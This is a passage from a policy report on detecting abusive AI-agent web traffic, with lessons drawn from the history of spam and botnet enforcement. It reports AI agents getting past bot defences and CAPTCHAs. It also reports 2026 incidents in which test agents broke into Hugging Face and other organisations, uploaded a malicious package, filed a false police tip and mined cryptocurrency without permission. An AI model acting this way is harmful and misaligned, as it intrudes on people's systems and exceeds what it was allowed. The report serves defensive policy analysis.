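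Agents on cloud servers were the easiest to identify, because each company's servers tended to look alike. Agents on a user's own computer shared its network address and often its browser, so only finer browser details could identify them. All the human visits came from the researchers' two Linux machines, so the 99 percent figure may not hold for real customers, who vary much more.

Both studies found that ordinary defences stopped far fewer agents than the researchers' classifiers could recognise. In Wang and colleagues' test, Cloudflare's free bot controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, which probably identified itself. In Fayolle and colleagues' test, OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome got past every defence, including CAPTCHAs, in at least one configuration. Settings meant to hide an agent often made it easier to spot, because they produced combinations of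 details that real browsers rarely show.

Some detectors miss agents because their designers gave them no category for agents. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to sort visitors into humans and bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three of the four classified 30 to 39 percent of those sessions as human. The researchers then trained new detectors with "agent" as a third category. These caught every agent session, even when the agent imitated human mouse movements, but still misclassified 0.7 to 1.5 percent of people as bots.

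Choudhary and colleagues tested only agents that control a browser through a common program, and the detectors had learned to recognise that program's traces, so the perfect result may not hold for agents that work in other ways. The comparison data was also limited, because they took their human examples from people solving CAPTCHAs and simulated the ordinary bots.

An agent designed to hide can do much better. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026), one such agent visited a test site 12 times without triggering any of the site's checks. That is a small sample, since checks that caught one in five visits would still miss all 12 about 7 percent of the time. The same checks wrongly flagged 2.58 percent of visits in records from Wang and colleagues' study. Those records did not cover mobile browsers, privacy extensions or assistive tools, so the error rate could be higher for a blind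 customer who fills in forms without a mouse.

All four studies tried to separate agents from people. A shop needs other evidence to separate abusive agents from legitimate ones, because the two may behave identically. That evidence could include the account's history, a run of failed payments or, if the model provider will share it, information about the instruction the agent received.

### Why most flagged visitors may be innocent

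When abuse is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more legitimate sessions than abusive ones. Suppose a website receives 1,000,000 sessions, of which 1 percent are abusive. Its detector catches 95 percent of the abusive sessions and wrongly flags 2 percent of the legitimate ones. It therefore flags 9,500 of the 10,000 abusive sessions and 19,800 of the 990,000 legitimate ones. Only about 32 percent of the flagged sessions are abusive, so blocking every flagged session would block about two legitimate sessions for every abusive one.

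The numbers are invented, but an error rate of 2 percent is within the range the studies found. The result depends heavily on how common abuse is. If 10 percent of sessions were abusive, as might happen on a login page during an attack, 84 percent of the flags would be right. If only 0.1 percent were abusive, fewer than 5 percent of the flags would be right.

Suppose the model provider can also check the same sessions. Its detector catches 90 percent of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the legitimate ones, and its mistakes are independent of the website's. If the site blocks a session only when both detectors flag it, it blocks 8,550 abusive sessions and 198 legitimate ones, so about 98 percent of the sessions it blocks are abusive.

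The same result follows from multiplying odds. Before any check, the odds that a session is abusive are 1 to 99. The site's flag multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, because an abusive session is 47.5 times as likely as a legitimate one to be flagged. The provider's flag multiplies them by 0.90/0.01, or 90:

**(1/99) × 47.5 × 90 ≈ 43**

Odds of 43 to 1 are a probability of about 98 percent.

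| When the site blocks | Abusive sessions blocked | Legitimate sessions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own detector flags the session | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| Either detector flags it | 9,950 | 29,502 | 25% |
| Both flag it, with independent mistakes | 8,550 | 198 | 98% |
| Both flag it, with overlapping mistakes | 8,550 | 3,960 | 68% |
| Both flag it, but half the abuse uses private models | 4,275 | 198 | 96% |

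The "either" row corresponds to the earlier example of a platform and a model provider filtering independently. The gain comes from combining the evidence before anyone blocks, but this also lets through 950 abusive sessions that the site would have stopped.

The gain also depends on how independent the two companies' mistakes are. The "overlapping mistakes" row assumes that the provider flags 20 percent, instead of 1 percent, of the legitimate sessions that the site has already flagged. Both could flag a security researcher who has permission to test a site, for example, because the requests look like an attack to the website and the instructions look like one to the model provider. But the website mostly looks at behaviour and the provider mostly looks at text, which is a reason to expect many of their mistakes to differ.

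Providers can't confirm abusive sessions that use privately run open-weight models. If half of the abusive sessions use such models, the remaining blocks are still nearly all correct, but more than half of the abuse gets through. A site could go back to its own detector for sessions without a known provider, but those include everyone who browses by hand, so it would again block many innocent people.

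In practice, the companies would also have to match a session on the website to a task in the provider's logs, and the provider would have to reveal something about what its customer was doing.

### Who noticed three incidents in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face noticed first, when its monitoring, which uses an AI model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. On July 16 the company announced the intrusion publicly and said it had told law enforcement. It had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know whose agents had caused them.

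OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an alert on June 27, before the intrusion began, about suspicious activity in its research systems. Staff traced the activity to a test of its models' hacking abilities but advised that they did not need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several such signs.

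On July 17, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It stopped the tests after another alert on July 19. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies compared records and concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on July 21.

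OpenAI was both the model provider and the operator of the agents, so it had far more information than its victim. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, later counted 70,000 messages between the agents, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Yet OpenAI did not link the intrusion to its agents until about a week after it ended. Because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests, the delay is weaker evidence of how quickly it would catch an abusive customer. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have classified the activity as unsafe.

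Published timelines differ on some of the dates:

- **First contact:** Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, worked from a talk that OpenAI gave in August, and lists its first message to Hugging Face under July 16. OpenAI's later report gives July 17.
- **Start of the attack:** Forlini dates it to July 9, using Hugging Face's technical timeline, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to July 11. They may be counting from different events, since the agents had reached the internet before they reached Hugging Face.
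- **Detection:** Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on July 13, Hugging Face detected it around July 11, a Saturday. But on Thursday, July 16, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week".

On every version, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

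OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic had incorrectly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access.

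On July 27, Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations and to Irregular, the company that had supplied the test environment. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account. PyPI, a public library of Python software, had detected a malicious package that one of the models uploaded and automatically removed it after about an hour. The removal did not alert Anthropic, which told PyPI about the incident only after its own review.

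Anthropic took two days to find intrusions that had gone unnoticed for up to three months, so the delay arose because it had the information but had not looked. If Anthropic had not searched its logs and told the victims, they might never have learned who was responsible. A criminal running an open-weight model would have no reason to search the logs or tell the victims.

In the third incident, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder to a police website while performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found the tip in the website's records, labeled as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic also notified the other government agencies that its models had affected and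 briefed the White House.

Here a public agency was also the destination platform. The spam label kept the tip away from detectives, which was enough to prevent most of the harm, but the police could not tell from the label who had sent the tip. They could have sought records to trace the sender, but they had no reason to investigate another spam message.

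## What did the fight against spam show?

Spam resembles abusive agent traffic in that machines send it in bulk at almost no cost, its senders are often anonymous, and it arrives mixed with messages people want. Legislators, prosecutors, mail providers, web hosts and banks have all tried to stop it, so its history offers some evidence of what each kind of enforcer can do.

### The CAN-SPAM Act

Unsolicited commercial email grew from an estimated 7 percent of all email in 2001 to more than half by 2003. Congress responded with the CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect in January 2004. The law's text, published in the United States Code as *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022), lets companies email people who never asked to hear from them, but not deceive them with forged routing information or misleading subject lines. Senders must also label advertisements,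 give a postal address, offer a way to opt out and honour opt-out requests within ten business days.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces the Act alongside other federal agencies. State attorneys general and internet service providers can also sue, but spam recipients cannot. A provider can claim up to $100 for each message with forged routing information, so a million such messages could in theory cost a spammer $100 million.

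The CAN-SPAM Act overrode state laws specific to commercial email, except those against falsehood or deception. According to the FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), a representative of California's attorney general complained that this took away useful state penalties, while marketers welcomed a single national standard.

Congress left providers' own filtering policies alone. In 2005, a federal appeals court allowed the University of Texas to block an online dating service's messages because the university, though a state body, was acting as an internet provider. A sender could therefore obey every rule in the Act and still have no right to reach an inbox.

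Private companies sued far more people than the government did. By late 2005, the FTC had brought 20 cases against 64 known defendants, and state attorneys general had brought three, one of them jointly with the FTC. Internet providers had sued more than 100 known defendants and more than 580 unidentified ones. AOL won a $13 million judgment against two spammers, and Microsoft settled with another for $7 million.

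But many spammers could not pay what they owed. In one case, the FTC suspended a $5.9 million judgment and settled for $485,000. Its largest penalty under the Act, announced in 2024, was $2.95 million against Verkada, a security camera company that had allegedly flooded potential customers with email. Verkada was an established business with an address and money, so it was a much easier target than the senders Congress had worried about most.

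### Did the law reduce spam?

Established retailers mostly obeyed the CAN-SPAM Act. When FTC staff tested 100 leading online merchants in 2005, all offered an opt-out and 89 percent honoured it. Spammers mostly ignored the Act. InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'* reported data from the email filtering company MX Logic showing that no more than 7 percent of spam ever complied. By the Act's third year, the share was below 1 percent.

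In *CAN SPAM Act*, Kigerl (2009) examined about 2.07 million spam emails that reached bait addresses between 1998 and 2008. The Act had no observable effect on the monthly volume of spam or on how much of it came from US network addresses. The second result is weak evidence of where spammers lived, since they often sent mail through hijacked computers.

A law that has no effect when it passes might still deter people once it is enforced. Kigerl (2015), in *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, tested this with 5.5 million messages and news reports of prosecutions. Months with more trials or convictions tended to be followed by months with less spam. Fines made no measurable difference, perhaps because successful spammers could afford them. More news stories about detained spammers were associated with more spam, but more total days in detention were associated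 with less. Kigerl suggests that very short detentions made the punishment look trivial.

These are correlations between monthly totals, and with so many measures of enforcement, some could match changes in spam by chance. Even if prosecutions did have an effect, some spammers may have moved instead of stopping. *Email spam origins* (2018) found that more trials and media attention predicted less spam associated with the United States, with the largest effect on the use of US domain names, which spammers can replace with foreign ones without sending less spam.

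Kigerl says few cases were brought because the FTC was underfunded and providers had little profit motive to sue, since recipients bear most of the cost of spam. One remedy would be to let recipients sue too, but they would have even more trouble than providers finding the sender. Senator John McCain predicted in 2004 that such a right would mostly burden legitimate businesses while spammers remained at large.

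### Why the FTC refused to build a do-not-email registry

The Act also required the FTC to draw up a plan for a national do-not-email registry, similar to the popular list of phone numbers that telemarketers may not call. The FTC concluded in *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) that such a list would not reduce spam and might increase it.

Spammers could have used the registry to find working addresses. A marketer would submit a mailing list, and the registry would send it back without the addresses of people who had opted out. If a spammer submitted a million guesses and got 950,000 back, the 50,000 missing addresses would all be real. Scrambling the addresses would not solve this, because the spammer could scramble the guesses the same way and see which ones disappeared.

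The FTC also doubted that it could catch violators. One large internet provider collected more than 45 million spam messages in 2003 and could link only about 2.6 million of them to anyone. Those came from 271 parties, and the provider learned enough to sue or warn just 91. Its legal teams spent about 12,100 hours on this, or 133 hours for each of the 91, before any litigation began. In Washington State, a prosecutor needed four months and 14 formal demands for information to identify one spammer.

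Telemarketers were much easier to trace than bulk emailers. Telephone companies charge the caller, so they keep a record of who called, and the FTC often needed only one formal demand, or none, to identify one. Robocallers later weakened this advantage by hiding behind false numbers. Most telemarketers were also law-abiding businesses that cared about their reputations, whereas most bulk emailers seemed not to.

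A stricter law was not clearly more effective. The United Kingdom began requiring consent for marketing emails to individuals in December 2003, when spam made up 54.9 percent of the country's email. By April 2004 the share had risen to 60.1 percent. Four months is a short test, but British authorities had the same trouble finding senders.

The FTC wanted the industry to make senders prove where their messages came from, and said it might eventually make a standard compulsory if companies failed to agree on one. In November 2004, it held a summit on this with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. More than 300 people attended, and the industry organised its own, larger meeting the following summer. The FTC never imposed a standard.

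In a study of whether to pay informants, the FTC identified three hurdles in spam cases: finding the spammer, proving that the spammer was legally responsible, and collecting money. Authenticating where a message came from helps mainly with the first.

A national list of websites that refuse agents would avoid the registry's first flaw, since website addresses are already public. It would still have the second flaw, because it would not make anonymous operators who ignored it easier to find. Site owners can already state their wishes in robots.txt, and the list would only copy those wishes to a central place.

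### Filters at both ends

Less spam reached inboxes anyway, mainly because mail providers got better at filtering it. AOL said that its members received 75 percent less spam in 2004 than in 2003. When FTC staff posted email addresses online in 2005 to attract spam, one free mail service blocked 86 percent of it and another blocked 95 percent. Some providers blocked more than 80 percent of incoming messages from entering their networks, often because the sending address had a record of spam.

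Filters made email usable, but spammers kept sending. Kigerl cites a Microsoft estimate that 97 percent of all email in 2009 was spam. The public paid for the filters. Consumers spent more than $2.6 billion over two years on software to protect their computers, including spam filters, and businesses spent nearly $1 billion on anti-spam products in 2004.

Filters also stopped wanted mail. Lyris, an email marketing company, found that American mail services wrongly filtered 3.3 percent of messages in the first quarter of 2005 and 1.4 percent in the second. Many providers put suspicious messages in a junk folder instead of deleting them, so recipients could correct mistakes.

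Some internet providers also stopped spam at its source. Spammers used hijacked home computers to send mail directly to other networks, bypassing the provider's mail server. These providers blocked that route and limited how many messages each customer could send. One reported that spam from hijacked computers on its network fell almost to zero in 2004. But most of the benefit went to other providers' customers. The world had more than 10,000 internet providers, and spammers could keep using the ones that did nothing.

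### How senders came to prove who they are

The basic email protocol lets a sender put almost anything in the "From" line. Three standards now help receivers check it. Suppose a shop emails a Gmail user:

1. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the shop publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Gmail checks whether the message came from one of them.
2. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the shop's mail server adds a cryptographic signature. Gmail uses a key that the shop has published to confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the signed parts.
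3. With DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), Gmail checks that SPF or DKIM succeeded for the same domain that the reader sees in the "From" line. If neither did, Gmail looks up whether the shop wants such messages delivered, treated as spam or rejected.

SPF often fails when someone forwards a message, because it then arrives from a server that is not on the list. A DKIM signature usually stays valid after forwarding, which is one reason to use both.

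For years, many senders didn't adopt the email authentication standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC, since receivers accepted their mail anyway. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo made all three a condition of delivery for bulk senders, which Google defines as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Google reported that Gmail users received 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion. Microsoft introduced similar rules for Outlook in 2025.

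Google's rules for bulk senders are stricter than the CAN-SPAM Act. Google gives senders two days to honour an opt-out, while the Act gives them ten business days. Google also requires them to keep spam complaints below 0.3 percent, which can exclude unsolicited mail that the law permits. It can enforce these rules by refusing the mail, without finding the sender or going to court.

Google's figures measure how much mail is authenticated, not how much is spam. A spammer can register a new domain, set up all three standards and send authenticated spam. Authentication does make a domain's reputation more useful, because spammers can't impersonate a bank's domain as easily and impostors do less damage to honest senders' reputations.

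### Cutting off hosts and payments

Spam can also depend on services that are harder to replace than a domain name. McColo, a web host in San Jose, California, housed the servers that controlled several of the largest spam botnets. In November 2008, Washington Post journalist Brian Krebs gave evidence about McColo to the companies that connected it to the internet. Two of them, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, cut it off without a court order.

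When McColo was disconnected, worldwide spam fell almost at once by half to three-quarters, depending on who measured it. A few days later, McColo briefly reconnected through another carrier, and botnet operators used the time to move their controls elsewhere. By late March 2009, Google's email security service, Postini, found that spam had returned to its old level. If spam recovered steadily from a 70 percent drop, the disconnection prevented about six weeks' worth of it, which is a lot for the effort involved.

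Payments proved a better target. Kigerl cites a spam operation that made one sale for every 12.5 million messages. A spammer with such a low success rate can respond to better filters by sending more mail, but still has to collect money from every buyer.

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the money made from spam in *Click Trajectories* (2011). They gathered nearly a billion links from spam over three months, followed them to shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and software, and tried to buy things. Of 120 attempted purchases, 56 went through completely, which revealed the banks that collected the payments. Three banks served the sellers of more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A seller could replace a blocked domain name cheaply and quickly, but finding another willing bank took longer and cost more.

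In a follow-up, *Priceless* (2012), McCoy and colleagues tracked sellers of counterfeit medicines and software for two years. During that time, brand owners made test purchases and reported the sellers' accounts to card networks, which pressed the banks to close them. Persistent complaints seriously disrupted the sellers, especially those selling software. Some began screening their customers to avoid test buyers and lost real sales as a result.

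The brand owners had a strong reason to do this work because the sellers were taking their customers. But their method only worked when there was something to buy. It could not be used against emails that spread viruses or against phishing, which tricks people into revealing personal information such as passwords. Both were already growing when the FTC reviewed the Act. An industry group counted 176 distinct phishing attacks in January 2004 and 14,135 in July 2005.

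### Private blocklists and their critics

Many mail providers rely on lists of suspected spam sources that other organisations maintain. One of the best known comes from Spamhaus, a nonprofit. In 2006, when Spamhaus was based in London, an Illinois marketing company called e360 Insight sued it for listing e360 as a spammer. Spamhaus stopped defending the case, arguing that an American court had no authority over it. The court ruled for e360 by default and awarded $11.7 million, without deciding whether e360 had sent spam.

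An appeals court threw out the award in 2007. The trial court then set damages at $27,002, and in 2011, after five years in court, the appeals court reduced them to $3 because e360 had failed to prove its losses. The trial judge had also refused to suspend Spamhaus's domain name, which would have disrupted its lawful work.

Mail providers can drop a blocklist that stops too much wanted mail, which gives Spamhaus a reason to be accurate. But a small sender listed by mistake has little influence over those providers, and the providers' customers may never know that the sender's mail was blocked.

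The Republican National Committee (RNC) brought a complaint against Google in 2022, alleging that Gmail sent nearly all RNC emails to spam for a few days at the end of each month, when fundraising matters most. Researchers at North Carolina State University had found that Gmail marked far more Republican than Democratic campaign emails as spam in 2020, while Outlook and Yahoo marked more Democratic ones. Those differences did not show that any company intended to favour a party, since filters also learn from how users treat messages.

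A federal judge dismissed the RNC's suit against Google in 2023. The judge thought it was a close question whether Google had acted in good faith, but found that the RNC had not shown enough to overcome Section 230's protection of filtering. An amended version failed in 2024. In 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned Google that partisan filtering could violate consumer protection law, although the agency had once encouraged better filters.

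Neither lawsuit produced a ruling on whether the filtering was accurate. Mail providers' legal freedom lets them act within seconds, but it also leaves senders with few ways to challenge a mistake.

### How well does the comparison fit agents?

Google and Yahoo could make bulk senders authenticate their email because the senders had to reach Google and Yahoo users. Agents visit millions of websites, and an ordinary shop cannot make an agent's developer adopt a standard by blocking the agent. The largest CDNs come closer to that power because they filter traffic for so many sites. Web Bot Auth, a method for signing bots' requests, could play a role similar to DKIM's in email.

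Mail providers also have more reason than websites to avoid wrongful blocks. Gmail serves the recipient, who may leave if wanted messages disappear. A website that blocks an agent acting for one of its own customers may gain from doing so. The success of spam filtering is therefore weak evidence that websites would filter agents fairly.

Knowing which company runs an agent would help a website less than knowing who sent a bulk email helps a mail service. A shop's domain mostly sends that shop's mail, so its reputation is a useful guide to whether a message is spam. But one agent product might book hotels for thousands of people and test stolen cards for a few. Gmail poses the same problem, since other mail services cannot block all of its mail to stop some spammers. They depend on Google to police its own accounts, and websites would similarly depend on the companies that run agents.

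Mistakes are also harder to undo with agent traffic. A mail filter can leave a doubtful message in a junk folder for days with little harm. A shop can hold a doubtful order for review, but must decide immediately whether to allow a login. The payment strategy only partly applies to agents, because fake shops that use agents to find buyers need a bank, while agents that break into websites do not.

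Some people nevertheless want AI companies to copy email's approach. *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing*, a 2026 CircleID article by the technology founder Justin Philip Flores, proposes a shared protocol for AI providers that would verify where a model's output came from, report on providers' reputations and make it possible to block harmful output before delivery. Flores points out that ordinary network tools can detect problems that AI developers miss. At Alibaba, a firewall alert was the first sign that a model had started using the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

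Under the proposal, governments would take the role of the large mail providers by buying AI services only from companies that use the protocol. Services that children can reach would also have to use it. Flores has written a draft standard and discloses a direct interest in its adoption.

Government contracts could give large AI providers a strong reason to comply. But the article is mainly about chatbots that harm children, and a protocol between a provider and its users would not let a website identify the visiting agent or check whether the account holder had authorised it. Criminals who run open-weight models on their own machines would also be unaffected, since they have no government contracts to lose.

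## What did the fight against botnets show?

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that one operator controls remotely. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) cites estimates that botnets sent 80 to 90 percent of spam in the late 2000s. Criminals also use botnets to steal bank passwords, fake clicks on advertisements and flood websites with traffic. Companies and governments have both led attacks on botnets, so the two can be compared more directly here than on spam.

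### How operators control a botnet

Botnet malware has to reach its operator to get instructions. In the simplest design, it contacts a control server at a domain name written into its code. Anyone who takes over that domain can redirect the infected devices to a harmless server, called a sinkhole. The devices stay infected, but the operator can't reach them.

Operators responded with control channels that were harder to take over. Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, made each computer try 250 new domain names a day. As Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) explain in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, the operators needed to register only one of those names, while defenders had to block them all. An industry coalition mostly managed this, but it failed twice in March 2009, which let the operators upgrade part of the botnet to a version that generated 50,000 names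 a day.

Other botnets have backup channels. In *Disrupting the Glupteba operation*, Google predicted that Glupteba's operators would try to regain control through instructions stored on the Bitcoin blockchain, which no company can take down. The Glassworm botnet had four channels, one of which hid server addresses in the titles of Google Calendar events. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike, Google Take Down Glassworm Botnet*, defenders cut all four at the same time.

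Defenders can attack a botnet by taking over its control channel, cleaning the infected devices or arresting the operators. Taking over the channel is quickest, but it leaves the devices vulnerable to being hijacked again. Cleaning them means reaching thousands or millions of owners. Arrests can also fail if other people have the code. In December 2017, three men pleaded guilty in the United States to creating Mirai, malware that hijacks devices such as internet-connected cameras. One of them had published the source code the year before, and other criminals kept building botnets with it.

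### Who led, and what came back

| Operation | Who had the information | Who had the legal power | What fell | How soon it returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac, 2010 | Microsoft and outside researchers | A US court, at Microsoft's request | 277 domain names | A botnet with related code appeared within a year |
| Rustock, 2011 | Microsoft and outside researchers | A US court, at Microsoft's request | Control servers in several US cities | It did not |
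| No-IP, 2014 | Microsoft | A US court, at Microsoft's request | More than 20 domains of a legitimate company | Microsoft gave them back within days |
| Coreflood, 2011 | The FBI and outside experts | The FBI, under court orders | Five servers and 29 domain names | It did not |
| Emotet, 2021 | Police and security researchers | Police in eight countries | Several hundred servers | About ten months |
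| Qakbot, 2023 | The FBI and its partners | Agencies in seven countries | A network of over 700,000 computers | About four months |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Security companies, academics and the FBI | US and foreign agencies | A network of at least 500,000 computers | About five weeks |
| IPIDEA, January 2026 | Google, Spur and Lumen | Courts, at Google's request | Control domains, cutting off millions of devices | Within months, by reselling rivals' capacity |
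| NetNut, July 2026 | Google and several security firms | The FBI and the US tax agency | Hundreds of domains | Unclear |
| Sality, August 2026 | CrowdStrike | US and European agencies | Domains and links between infected machines | Too early to tell |
| XCPE, November 2026 | Google and several security firms | Courts, at Google's request | Domains and servers controlling 1.3 million TV boxes | Too early to tell |

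Companies supplied much of the information for government-led operations, and had to go to court for the operations they led themselves. Neither kind of operation clearly worked better. Microsoft led the operation against Rustock and the FBI led the one against Coreflood, and both botnets stayed down. Emotet and GameOver Zeus returned after operations involving many agencies. Eleven well-known cases are too few to separate the effect of who led from the effect of the botnet operators' skill.

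### Microsoft's court orders

Microsoft needed a court order to take the Waledac botnet's domains. In February 2010, it persuaded a federal court in Virginia to order Verisign, which runs the .com registry, to cut them off without warning their owners. A public hearing would have given the operators time to move.

Microsoft relied partly on trademark law to act against Rustock, a botnet that sent billions of spam messages a day, because the spam misused Microsoft's name. US marshals accompanied Microsoft's staff as they removed control servers from hosting companies. Microsoft had its own reasons to pay for this, since spam burdened its Hotmail service and the hijacked computers ran Windows.

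The same secrecy went badly wrong with No-IP, a company that gives fixed names to home computers and cameras whose network addresses keep changing. Microsoft had found about 18,000 No-IP names that criminals used for malware. In June 2014, a federal court in Nevada let Microsoft take over No-IP's main domains without warning the company. Microsoft planned to block only the malicious names, but a technical error also cut off legitimate users. No-IP said that 1.8 million customers lost service.

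Unlike Waledac's operators, No-IP was a business with a known address, and it said it would have removed the malicious hostnames if Microsoft had asked. Microsoft later accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals. The judge had heard only from Microsoft, so the court order did little to protect No-IP's customers.

### Police commands on private computers

A sinkhole only stops new instructions from reaching a device. In April 2011, the FBI went further with Coreflood, malware that stole banking passwords. Under a court order, a replacement server sent infected computers in the United States a command to stop running the malware. Coreflood started again whenever a computer restarted, so the server had to keep repeating the command. Requests from infected US computers fell from nearly 800,000 a day to fewer than 100,000 in about ten days. The FBI asked owners for written consent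 before removing the malware completely.

Later operations removed malware without asking each owner. After police took over Emotet in January 2021, they sent infected computers a file that uninstalled the malware in April. By November, the operators of another botnet, Trickbot, were helping to spread a new version of Emotet.

In 2023, the FBI redirected the Qakbot botnet's traffic to its own servers, which sent infected computers a command to download an uninstaller, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. The authorities also seized more than $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. KEYT, a California news station, reported that the operation did not remove other malware from the same computers, so their owners could still be at risk.

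A company that sent such commands without legal authority might itself violate the CFAA, the main US law against hacking. But a US judge can now issue a single warrant covering hacked computers in many districts. This gives the state an advantage, but it did not keep Qakbot's operators out of business. The U.S. Department of Justice later alleged that the botnet's leader, whom it had indicted, went on supplying ransomware gangs by other methods. The department also sued to take more than $24 million in virtual assets, which it hopes to use to compensate victims.

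### Joint operations

Criminals used the GameOver Zeus botnet to steal more than $100 million from bank accounts. It had no central server to seize, because infected computers passed instructions to one another. In June 2014, security companies and academics worked out how to feed those computers false lists of their neighbours, while the FBI and foreign police obtained the necessary orders. A new version appeared about five weeks later. Asghari and colleagues describe the operation as "more a tug of war" than a definitive takedown. The United States charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the botnet and offered $3 million for information leading to an arrest.

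Defenders used a similar method against Sality, another botnet without a central server. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, tricked the network into cutting off its infected machines. Agencies seized the botnet's domains, and the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation is helping internet service providers find the infected machines. CrowdStrike says the operator cannot recover the network. However, officials have not named the operator, who could build another botnet.

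The operation also came very late. Sality had infected more than 11 million devices since 2003, while CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* puts the number of infected machines at just over 15,000. Europol, the European Union's police agency, said law enforcement had been working on the case since 2017.

Coordinating a botnet takedown takes time, but acting alone can ruin an investigation. When carriers disconnected McColo, the web host behind several spam botnets, police made no arrests. In IT Pro's *The war on botnets*, security researcher Alex Lanstein says the lack of coordination also lost a great deal of intelligence. Joint takedowns also raise legal problems, including limits on what private firms may do for the state.

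Only states can make arrests, and suspects often live in countries that won't hand them over. The U.S. Department of Justice charged 16 people over DanaBot, malware that stole data and attacked sensitive networks, but a charge does not put anyone in custody. Agencies therefore also keep targeting the botnets themselves. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled four botnets in March 2026 that together had compromised more than three million devices.

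### Residential proxy networks

A residential proxy service is a botnet if it relays traffic through people's devices without their consent. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, lists account takeovers, advertising fraud and mass scraping for AI projects among the uses of these services. Action against these services can therefore directly affect abusive agent traffic.

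In January 2026, Google took legal action against the domains used to control IPIDEA, a Chinese residential proxy network. iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network* reports that Google had seen more than 550 threat groups use it in one week. The action removed millions of devices from the network, but CyberScoop's *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network* notes that some of IPIDEA's infrastructure survived.

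IPIDEA then rebuilt its service by reselling capacity bought from competitors. Its customers could also switch to other providers. Benjamin Brundage, founder of the proxy-tracking company Synthient, told Krebs (2026), in *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*, that NetNut became much more popular after the action against IPIDEA.

NetNut belonged to Alarum Technologies, a Nasdaq-listed Israeli company. On June 19, 2026, three security firms published evidence connecting NetNut to Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices. Alarum had denied that NetNut was a botnet and reserved the right to sue over damaging reports. Such a threat might silence a small research company but is less likely to deter the FBI, which seized NetNut's domains on July 2.

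At the same time, Google used its powers as a platform. In *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group describes closing accounts that NetNut used to control devices and disabling Android apps that contained NetNut's software. Google could do both under its own rules. The group expects individual networks to keep recovering through resale, so it wants to act against several connected providers at once.

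In November, Google acted against XCPE, a botnet made up mostly of TV boxes. Google concluded that their manufacturer, Videostrong, had infected them on purpose. Google tests Android devices for security, but Videostrong got around the tests by loading the malware when a customer first switched on the box. Google stopped doing business with Videostrong and took legal action against its domains and servers. Experts expected the operation to cut the botnet's access to more than 10 million other devices, but the criminals who bought that access have other ways to spread their software.

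XCPE committed advertising fraud, as did BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than 10 million devices whose operators Google sued in 2025. Google sells online advertising, so it had a strong interest in stopping both. A network that only tested stolen cards at small shops might not attract such a wealthy opponent.

Publicity alone can also change what proxy companies do. In January 2026, Synthient showed that criminals were using residential proxies to reach other devices inside people's homes and add them to Kimwolf, a botnet that flooded websites with traffic. Dozens of proxy providers fixed the weakness, and Kimwolf broke into smaller, more manageable pieces. Synthient did not need a court order or control of any network. Resellers were much slower to respond than the providers.

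### Cleaning up through internet service providers

*Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (2012) notes that only internet service providers can link a network address to a customer. They can therefore warn or disconnect the owners of infected devices.

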